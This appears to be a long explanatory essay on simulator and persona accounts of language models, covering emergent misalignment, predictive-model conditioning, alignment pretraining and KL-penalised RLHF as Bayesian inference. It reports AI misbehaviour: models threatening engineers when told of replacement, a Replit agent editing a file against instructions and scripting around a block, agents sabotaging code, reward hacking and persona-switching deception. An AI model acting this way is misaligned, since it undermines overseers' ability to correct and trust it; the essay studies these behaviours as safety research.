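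The game is good evidence that the model doesn't secretly choose an object at the start, though Shanahan and colleagues give no figures for how often the answer changes. A model that can keep private notes could also write "frog" in them at the start. The game is much weaker evidence about goals. If a chatbot shows different aims on different tries, it hadn't settled on one. If it shows the same aim every time, the conversation may have left only one kind of character possible, or the network may have an aim of its own, stored in its weights and so present on every try. The game cannot distinguish these two explanations, so it cannot support the claim that the simulator has no goals at all.

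The paper is also mainly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects their account, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down. They cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022) in which some forms of RLHF made chatbots more likely to express a wish for self-preservation. They would still treat such a wish as part of a role, but that doesn't explain how training on reward changes which role the model plays.

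### What critics made of the simulator

A reviewer on the forum that published janus's essay thought its core thesis was wrong. The reviewer argued that simulating something means working out how it develops from one moment to the next, and that there is no reason to think GPT predicts text this way. A hash function, for example, scrambles an input into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. If a web page gives the code before the input, the model would have to reverse the hash to predict the input, just as it would have to factor the product of two primes to predict the primes. Simulating the writer would not help, because the writer started with the input. The reviewer thought that the loss covering only one token at a time explained far more about GPT than any tendency to simulate.

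Another commenter replied that this criticism misread the thesis, which is that GPT simulates the text itself. On this reading, the state of the simulated world is everything written so far, and the network is the rule that leads from one state to the next. This does not require the network to contain a model of the writer or of the Earth.

This weaker version of the thesis is easy to defend, but it tells us very little about what happens inside the network. Any program that generates text one token at a time, even one that schemes, is a rule for extending text. So the claim that GPT has no aims of its own doesn't follow from "GPT is a simulator" and needs separate support. A third commenter warned that even if every model trained this way is a simulator in some sense, the character of such a model is an empirical question, and people can easily accept a doubtful prediction because the definition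 attached to it is defensible.

Other readers complained that anyone who had used GPT already knew what was in the essay. janus largely agreed, calling most of it obvious and uncontroversial, but defended it as a way to point these things out to people who had missed them and give words to people who couldn't express them. That seems a fair description of its contribution, since it gave people a way to ask whether a goal belongs to the network or to a character but didn't provide a method for answering the question.

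### The persona selection model

The most developed version of the account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim no originality for the underlying idea and set out to test it against what researchers have since learned about trained assistants. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training, meaning everything the developer does afterwards to produce an assistant, refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users mainly deal with this persona.

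The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If training reinforces response y to prompt x, personas that would probably have given y gain weight, and personas that would not have given it lose weight:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona answers x with y.

The account thus predicts that training the Assistant on an example of one behaviour will change its other behaviour too, because the training makes it more like the sort of person who would behave that way.

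The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained language models to fill in a few lines of a user's unfinished program, always with a security flaw the user had not asked for. The trained models then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Such replies were rare, but more common than before the training.

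An example with invented numbers illustrates how the persona account explains this. Suppose the model starts with three hypotheses about what kind of person the Assistant is, and each kind has a certain chance of inserting a flaw without being asked.

| Persona | Starting weight | Chance of an unrequested flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 6% | under 0.1% |
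| Careless | 9% | 10% | 60% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 34% | 74% |

Now suppose the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. All three personas would be about equally likely to comply, so the example gives no evidence about which of them the Assistant is, and the weights do not change. Experiments by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues (2025) support this. When researchers train a model on the same flawed code but change the prompts to request the flaws, the broad misalignment does not appear. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the change in prompts to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

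This contrast is the strongest support for the account, since the reinforced code is the same in both cases and only its meaning differs. It also matters for the older argument, because if reward simply strengthened the production of insecure code, or taught the model to want reward, it is hard to see why changing the request should determine whether the model later talks of world domination.

Two further results from Betley's group follow the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as though it were in the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the murderous one of the first when told the year was 1984.

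One reader objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean no harm, so if the models had stayed friendly, one could have said that they had correctly inferred a careless Assistant. The table partly supports this objection, because the careless persona gains most from the first example and would stay ahead for longer with other starting numbers. One of the three researchers replied that few of the flaws were the kind that careless people produce. He estimated that about a sixth of the training examples needlessly gave every user of a computer full access to a file. The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away but still wanted the account to make surprising predictions in advance. That demand is reasonable, because nobody has measured the starting weights on which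 the predictions depend. Taken literally, the formula also implies that many examples would leave almost no doubt about the Assistant's character, but the models in the experiment were only occasionally malicious.

### Evidence from inside the network

A fine-tuned model's behaviour can be explained in several ways, but researchers can also examine its internal representations. Marks and colleagues report that researchers mostly find representations the model already had before post-training, which is evidence against the idea that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and one fitted to a base model usually still works on the same model after post-training. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm that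 respond to people showing these traits in ordinary text, and artificially activating one of them made the Assistant show the same trait.

Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among the features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, they identified the one that most strongly controlled the effect and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up or down increased or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning apparently used a type of character that the model had already learned.

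The Assistant seems to have a predecessor of this kind. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues identify a direction in the internal activity of several models that measures how fully a model is in its usual Assistant role. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end makes it more likely to identify as something else. The direction also exists in the corresponding base models, where Marks and colleagues say it appears to represent helpful, professional kinds of people.

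These studies are stronger evidence than the behavioural ones because the researchers intervened on the representations and saw the behaviour change. But they may be a biased sample. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining could be easier to interpret with present tools than features created by post-training, in which case researchers would find inherited ones more often. Post-training does create some new features. One study put them at under 1% of the total, and many concern behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing a request.

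A model's stated goal may reveal little about its training. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with a reminder to itself to be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the thought with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training could plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the best-known goal given to AIs in writing about AI takeover.

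### Behaviour that does not look like a character's

Assistants also do things that no person would do, several of which Marks and colleagues discuss as complicating evidence. Models that handle advanced mathematics well have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, began its answer by saying that this was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine a character whom such a string would persuade.

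They explain this as a failed attempt by the network to portray the Assistant. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but was writing a character in either case. The number would count against the persona account only if it served some unrelated purpose, such as sending a coded message to a reader. In the arithmetic case, they suspect that the network represents the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to suspiciously simple questions.

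This explanation may well be true, and it is the natural one for plain errors like the decimals. But if it is used freely, almost no observation could count against the account, since any behavior that doesn't look like a character's can be attributed to poor acting. The explanation needs independent evidence that the network lacks the relevant ability, and in the arithmetic case the network clearly had the answer.

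### Whether anything outside the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in an AI assistant. At one end of the range they describe, the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a many-tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. They are confident that a network can acquire aims without any persona, because programs trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, without human examples, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. They still expect post-training to use personas, since a pretrained model already has them and they are suited to answering people in conversation.

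Some of their observations count against a strong form of the shoggoth view. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, as a base model might. An agent with stable goals of its own would presumably have shown some sign of them in this case.

Another experiment, however, suggests that the model is not a neutral simulator, because the Assistant's preferences affected what it wrote in the user's voice. The researchers wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant an easy probability problem, which the model is known to like, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of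 the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails exchanged, the model kept favouring the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

So post-training had affected more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues see at least three possible explanations, and the experiment does not show which is right. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may have learned to tell stories in which events go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into whatever else the model writes.

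They also describe an intermediate case. A network trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple routine that tries one persona after another until the user stays. Every persona could be sincere and none need care about engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it. Deception could arise in the same way. A model that must deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to portray a liar, or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. In the second case, examining the personas alone would not reveal the deception.

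Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give aims outside the persona more opportunity to form. Their impression is that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they report no measurement of this.

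## Dangers that a pure predictor would still pose

A language model could be dangerous even if it had no aims, either inside the Assistant persona or outside it. The older argument traced the danger to a system that wants reward, so rejecting that picture removes only one route to harm. Some of the people who describe other routes also think language models are best understood as predictors.

### Harmful output without a harmful aim

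Under janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a predictor can portray an agent with any aim, including a harmful one. Bereska and Gavves (2023) warn in *Taming Simulators* that a powerful enough simulated agent may be dangerous because its words reach real people. They cite a chatbot that convinced a Google engineer in 2022 that it was sentient and asked him to help it break out.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story in which no character means harm. A developer has tuned a GPT model to answer questions. The model has no wants, no memory between runs, and no more foresight than a person could manage in about ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that calls a language model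 to list ideas for getting paperclips, calls it again to write code for each idea, and runs all the code.

The model wrote this program while portraying a helpful expert, which required no ambition of its own. Such an expert would know that language models can turn ideas into simple programs. Even the command for calling the model is a guess, since the model has no information about how it is being run. But the program has a goal and takes steps towards it, so a system that was not an agent has produced an agent.

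The developer in the story sensibly does not run the program. If he did, it might crash or order a great many paperclips. In the worst case, one call to the model identifies poor coordination between the program's parts and returns code to fix it. Later calls improve that code, spread it to other computers on the network and store their results in a shared database. All the improvement happens in the programs around the model, which is no cleverer than before.

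For this to happen, the model must write code that works despite the model's own mistakes, repeated calls must improve the system, and somebody must let the code run. People have been very willing to let models' code run. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* recounts how an AI agent at the software company Replit edited a critical file against instructions. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to bypass the block and tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report experiments in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These systems had training well beyond text prediction, so they are evidence about what happens when a model's output acts directly on the world, but not about what a pure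 predictor would write.

The weakest step in Veedrac's story is the assumption that a good predictor would give brilliant answers. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, and most people's advice on paperclips is not brilliant. The model in the story had also been tuned to be informative, and a plain base model would need a prompt that called for an extremely capable adviser. A commenter on Veedrac's essay instead disputed the claim that a system's agency is independent of its power to optimize, calling it clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. The story partly supports the commenter, since the model's answer became more agent-like as it became more effective. But Veedrac also expects powerful systems to do their damage through agents, and denies only that the model must have wanted to create one.

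Veedrac offers no remedy and expects simple restrictions to fail. A model that is blocked from calling itself can still output a suggestion to call another model, and one limited to advice about a factory can output a recommendation for a machine that is dangerous to build. Veedrac concedes that it is easier to avoid optimizing the wrong things when there is no agent. Declining to run the program is therefore a real safeguard, but only if everyone with access to such a model does so.

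### Predicting text that an AI might have written

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues hoped to use predictors to do difficult research safely. In their approach, called conditioning, the model uses the prompt as evidence about what sort of world would contain that text, then predicts how the text would continue in that world. Given what looks like the opening of a paper solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend), the model should predict the rest of the paper.

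The most likely author of a text may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, it will become the most likely author of more kinds of excellent work. If the model infers that the author wants to deceive readers, an accurate prediction of the text will deceive them too.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and hostile to them, already exists in secret. Suppose also that such an AI would be certain to produce the text in the prompt. Then

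P(AI | text) = P(AI) / [P(AI) + P(no AI) × P(text | no AI)].

| Chance that the text would appear without such an AI | Chance that the AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the hidden AI had only a 1% chance of producing the text, the last figure would fall from 91% to 9%. But the general point holds that a source like the hidden AI becomes more probable as the work a user requests becomes more astonishing.

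A model could be dangerous in this way without being superintelligent or having trained on any text by a superintelligence. It only has to know that a superintelligence could exist. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whom nobody should trust. For planning purposes, they assume that reading such a text would always be fatal. This is very cautious, because a model of roughly human ability could imitate a superintelligence with only roughly human cunning.

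Hubinger and colleagues have only slight evidence that models infer when a text was written by an AI. One version of GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI with "This article was written by an AI writer," but it had already been tuned to follow instructions, which might have made it more inclined to mention AI. Other informal tests suggested that GPT-3.5 did not predict the future when asked to. It often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they carried dates after 2022, even when it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The judgments were erratic, and they concluded only weakly that the model treated text from the future as fiction. A model like that, asked for a paper from 2050, would write what someone today might invent. This would make it less likely to imitate future AIs, but it might still infer that an AI had written an extraordinary paper dated today.

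The proposed remedies are meant to raise the probability that the model assigns to a human author. A prompt could include news that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, or that a nuclear war has halted AI development while some safety researchers survived. But a prompt supplies only text, which a hidden AI could have faked, so it cannot lower the probability of such an AI below the model's initial estimate. Unlikely news also makes fakery a more likely explanation. Developers could train only on old text or remove everything written by AIs, but the model would then know less, and a hidden AI might still get people to write for it. They could also divide a large problem into short, separate tasks that people could plausibly finish. But if each answer independently has a probability p of having a malign author, the first such answer will appear after about 1/p answers on average.

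The simplest remedy is to ask the predictor for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning might safely produce work somewhat beyond an ordinary person's ability, but not work beyond what any conceivable human society could achieve.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Once people use a model, its predictions can change the outcomes they describe, whereas during pretraining they cannot change the text. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, shareholders may sell and cause the fall. This requires only that people act on the prediction. The effect is more worrying if the model takes their reaction into account, because several different predictions may then be correct.

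Suppose investors believe whatever a model predicts. If it predicts a 10% chance of a crash, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it predicts 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both predictions are *fixed points*, meaning that they remain correct after people react to them. But the average log loss is 0.33 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. A model that chose its predictions for their accuracy would therefore choose the 99% prediction and cause the panic. Hubinger and colleagues fear the same preference on a larger scale because highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, and they point out that dead people are easier to predict than live ones.

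Pretraining neither encourages nor discourages this kind of reasoning, because the model's predictions could not have affected the training text. How the model behaves once its predictions do have effects depends on how it generalises, and the argument gives no way to determine that. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that small learners sometimes exploit their influence on later data, but those learners had such influence during training.

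People may act on a prediction in ways that bring about a future they consider bad. A shareholder who hears that the price will fall does better to sell, even if all the shareholders would be better off holding. And if people acted only on attractive predictions, a model choosing among fixed points (predictions that remain accurate after people respond to them) would have an incentive to find futures that merely looked attractive.

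The most direct remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. People could commit themselves to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, then prompt the model with a case in which that number had come up. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because other AI systems might anticipate the prediction and influence people themselves, and because a deceptive AI could have faked the rare draw. They see more promise in asking about the past, or about worlds without any powerful AI. A fully consequence-blind model would avoid the problem, but even defining consequence-blindness is hard because a prediction can have effects in so many ways.

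### What models learn from writing about AI

A predictor that has to portray an AI draws on what people have written about AIs, which includes a great deal about treacherous ones. Euronews (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, in tests before its release in 2025, sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which AI models behaved harmfully, and says that the company had not yet seen such behaviour in real use. Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). To test this explanation, researchers need models that differ only in the text they were trained on.

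For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most writing about AI by replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a dangerous temptation. One model's synthetic texts showed the AIs giving in, and the other's showed them resisting.

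The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but none for the questions drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

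| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects how a model portrays AI. The effect of frightening stories is less clear. Adding them made a small difference on one set of questions and none on the other. Removing text about AI made a larger difference, but the filter also removed neutral discussion, and the model may simply have learned less about the temptations in the scenarios.

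Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned more clearly what to avoid. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards their earlier rates.

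As a remedy, Tice and colleagues propose adding good examples, which worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and models trained with them lost two to four percentage points on average across ordinary ability tests. But the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and their assistant training included no reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

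OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added that missing step. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents, about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs. They then trained the models to reason, using reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but left out safety training. On the original questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On more realistic conversations, they showed no consistent difference, and on one test the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

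Anthropic had a more encouraging result with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to stop behaviour such as blackmail. Anthropic says that training on prompts very like the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, did generalise when combined with stories about an admirable AI. The combination cut the rate of harmful actions in such tests to less than a third of what it had been. This suggests that documents can affect how a model acts as well as how it answers questions, though it doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the blackmail.

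A model can even learn to think like a reward maximizer by predicting text. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents which said that Claude was driven to maximize reward and often cheated to get it. The documents contained no examples of cheating to copy. After this training, a small Claude model's rate of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader, rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Its rate of explicit reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.1% to 4.5%, although it had received no reward for such reasoning. Documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered the rate of reward hacking to 2.9%.

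AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless thinks such effects will matter little in practice. It argues that later training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that Hu's documents were unusually prominent because Hu trained the model on them in a separate, concentrated stage. In Hu's experiments, realistic assistant training removed nearly all of the most serious misbehaviour. If the problem proved important, the group would rather have developers filter their training data than ask everyone to stop writing about dangerous AI.

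The filtering result in *Alignment Pretraining* weakens the point about prominence, because the removed text was ordinary web text spread throughout the corpus. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues complicates the point about later training. They took models whose assistant training had left them with very little reward-seeking and gave them reinforcement learning in a toy setting that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more afterwards, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a reward-driven Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

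## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian conditioning

Of the stages in an assistant's training, reinforcement learning on scores from a reward model best fits the older argument. Yet Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that even this stage has more in common with conditioning a predictor. Their argument depends on the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best possible model is the one Bayes' rule would give if the starting model were a prior belief about what to write and the reward were evidence. Training would do this conditioning by changing the weights, whereas a prompt conditions a predictor without changing them.

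### What reward alone asks for

Take a single prompt and let x stand for a complete response to it. The model writes x with probability π(x), and x earns the reward r(x). Plain reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward,

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x),

where the sum runs over every possible response up to some maximum length. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the highest possible value of J is the reward of the best response. The model reaches that value only by putting all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety distribution collapse.

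Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a request. It writes A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.05. A labeler would approve of A with probability 0.2, of B with probability 0.5 and of C with probability 0.9. If the reward is the chance of approval, the model starts with an average reward of 0.31. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.9, is to write C every time.

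Korbak and colleagues stress that a better reward or a more thorough search would not prevent this. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would still be a model that always gives the same answer, which they would not want. Whether such a model is desirable depends on the task. A person who asks for the shortest route through a maze has no use for variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar case for translation and summarization, where users may want only the best output, but they reply that a model with a full distribution can show how uncertain it is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second reply is weaker, because a model's most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

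### The penalized objective and its optimum

RLHF subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π0), where KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/π0(x)].

Here π0 is the starting model, which does not change during training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. To find the best π, write r(x) as β log exp(r(x)/β) and put everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (π0(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

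The quantity π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) is a weight for each response. These weights do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Replacing the weight in the objective with Z π\*(x) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model, the reward and β. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the divergence from π\* in the second term. That divergence is zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible model. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proved it along similar lines.

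The exponential turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. If one response scores β points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies Z and all the weights by the same factor. A response that the starting model could never write still has zero probability, however high its reward.

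### When the formula is literally Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a response once we know that a labeler approved of it:

P(x | approved) = P(x) P(approved | x) / P(approved).

This matches the formula for π\* term by term if β is 1 and the reward r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a labeler approves of x. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, Z is the starting model's overall approval rate, and π\* is the starting model conditioned on approval.

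If the starting model answers the request 1,000 times, it will write response A about 700 times, B 250 times and C 50 times. The labeler approves 140 of the As, 125 of the Bs and 45 of the Cs. Among the 310 approved responses, about 45% are A, 40% are B and 15% are C. Throwing away the rejected responses is called rejection sampling, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it reaches this kind of target without any training. The target of reinforcement learning with β at 1 is a model that produces the same mixture without having to discard any responses.

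The table shows the target for other values of β, with the reward still equal to the log probability of approval.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Setting β to 0.1 raises each approval probability to the tenth power, which is equivalent to updating ten times on the same evidence. If ten labelers judged each response independently and only unanimous approval counted, this would be ordinary conditioning on a stricter test. But a reward model is a single network, and counting its estimate ten times treats its errors as though ten separate people had confirmed them. The mistake is clearer when the reward is the log probability that an answer is true. A person who learns that an answer is true can update on that fact only once. (By the same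 reckoning, InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 counts the evidence fifty times.)

Korbak and colleagues derive the Bayesian result for β = 1 and remark that other values can be absorbed into the reward. This is correct. For any β, and any reward with a maximum r_max, one can define an imaginary event that has probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β) when the response is x, and π\* is then the starting model conditioned on that event. But the event may not correspond to anything that anyone has observed or cares about. Although the formula always has the form of Bayes' rule, we can say the model has been conditioned on being *good* only if the reward and β match a real probability.

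RLHF comes fairly close to Bayesian conditioning, because the differences between its rewards are log odds of a labeler's preference. When the KL coefficient β is 1, the target odds between two responses are the starting model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds. If the starting model is four times as likely to write a dull frog story as a lively one, and labelers prefer the lively one three times out of four, the odds of the lively story against the dull one rise from 1:4 to 3:4. But the evidence is about what labelers prefer, so a story that fools them into preferring it gains as much as one that deserves their preference.

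Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not cover one regularity in real training runs. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that average reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula partly explains this. If the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the target for a given β has an average reward higher by s²/β and a divergence of s²/2β², so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relationship holds between the ideal end points for different values of β. A training run has one β and passes through unfinished models on the way, and it does not follow from the derivation that those models should lie on the same curve.

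### Where the penalty came from

Language model training took the penalty from earlier work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and found, as others had, that its melodies wandered. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. Because the rules were too crude to define a good melody, the researchers kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for diverging from it. Their objective was the one above, up to a constant factor.

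They also tried a simpler reward that added the log probability of each note under the original network to the score from the rules. The two versions differ because the KL penalty has two parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π0) = β Σ π(x) log π0(x) − β Σ π(x) log π(x).

The first part rewards the model for writing text to which the starting model assigns high probability. The second is β times the model's entropy, which rewards it for spreading probability across responses. The simpler reward contains only the first part, and Jaques and colleagues note that its optimal policy is deterministic. In the three-response example with β at 1, the responses would score log 0.14, log 0.125 and log 0.045, and the best policy would always write A. Rewarding probable text therefore does not preserve variety unless the objective also rewards entropy.

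Jaques and colleagues took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory developed by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others. KL control is part of a wider approach called control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a problem of probability. The method uses an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "optimality", which is true with probability exp(r) for an action with reward r. Rewards must be zero or negative, since a probability can't exceed 1. The policy is the posterior distribution over actions, given that the variable is true.

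This history limits what the Bayesian reading can show about language models in particular. Korbak and colleagues point out in the paper on distribution matching that if the starting model gives every sequence the same probability, the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such bonuses to train agents from scratch. Those agents also approximate a posterior, but their prior is uniform and contains nothing learned. RLHF differs because its prior, π0, is a model that has already learned to write like people, and the penalty matters because it preserves some of what π0 learned.

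### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They borrow the idea of double dissociation from neuropsychology, where one patient who can understand but not speak and another who can speak but not understand show that the two abilities are partly separate. RLHF combines reward maximization with matching a target distribution. They claim that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while matching a target distribution works without reinforcement learning, and they conclude that distribution matching accounts for the success of RLHF.

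Their main example of matching without reinforcement learning is generative distributional control, introduced by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The user first sets requirements for the texts. Some apply to every text, such as a requirement that it contain the word "amazing". Others apply to the texts as a group, such as a requirement that half of the biographies be about women. The method then finds the distribution that meets the requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model. If every text must pass a yes-or-no test, this distribution is the original model conditioned on passing, which means that failing texts are removed and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up.

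When a requirement applies to the texts as a group, the target distribution multiplies the probability of texts with the desired feature by a constant. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To raise that share to half, the target must multiply the probability of each biography of a woman by about 12.5, relative to biographies of men.

The last step trains a model to match the target. Generative distributional control minimizes KL(π\* ‖ π), which averages over texts from the target, whereas RLHF minimizes KL(π ‖ π\*), which averages over texts from the model. The direction matters when the match is imperfect. For example, if a model reproduces texts that make up half of the target's probability in the right proportions but never writes the rest, KL(π ‖ π\*) is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π\* ‖ π) is infinite.

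Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning on 17 yes-or-no requirements. One required a classifier to rate the text as very positive. Plain reinforcement learning produced lines such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". They also tried rewarding a text by its probability under the target, which is close to the simpler reward from the music experiments. The model then wrote the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples. Across the 17 experiments, their method stayed closest to GPT-2 and gave the most varied text.

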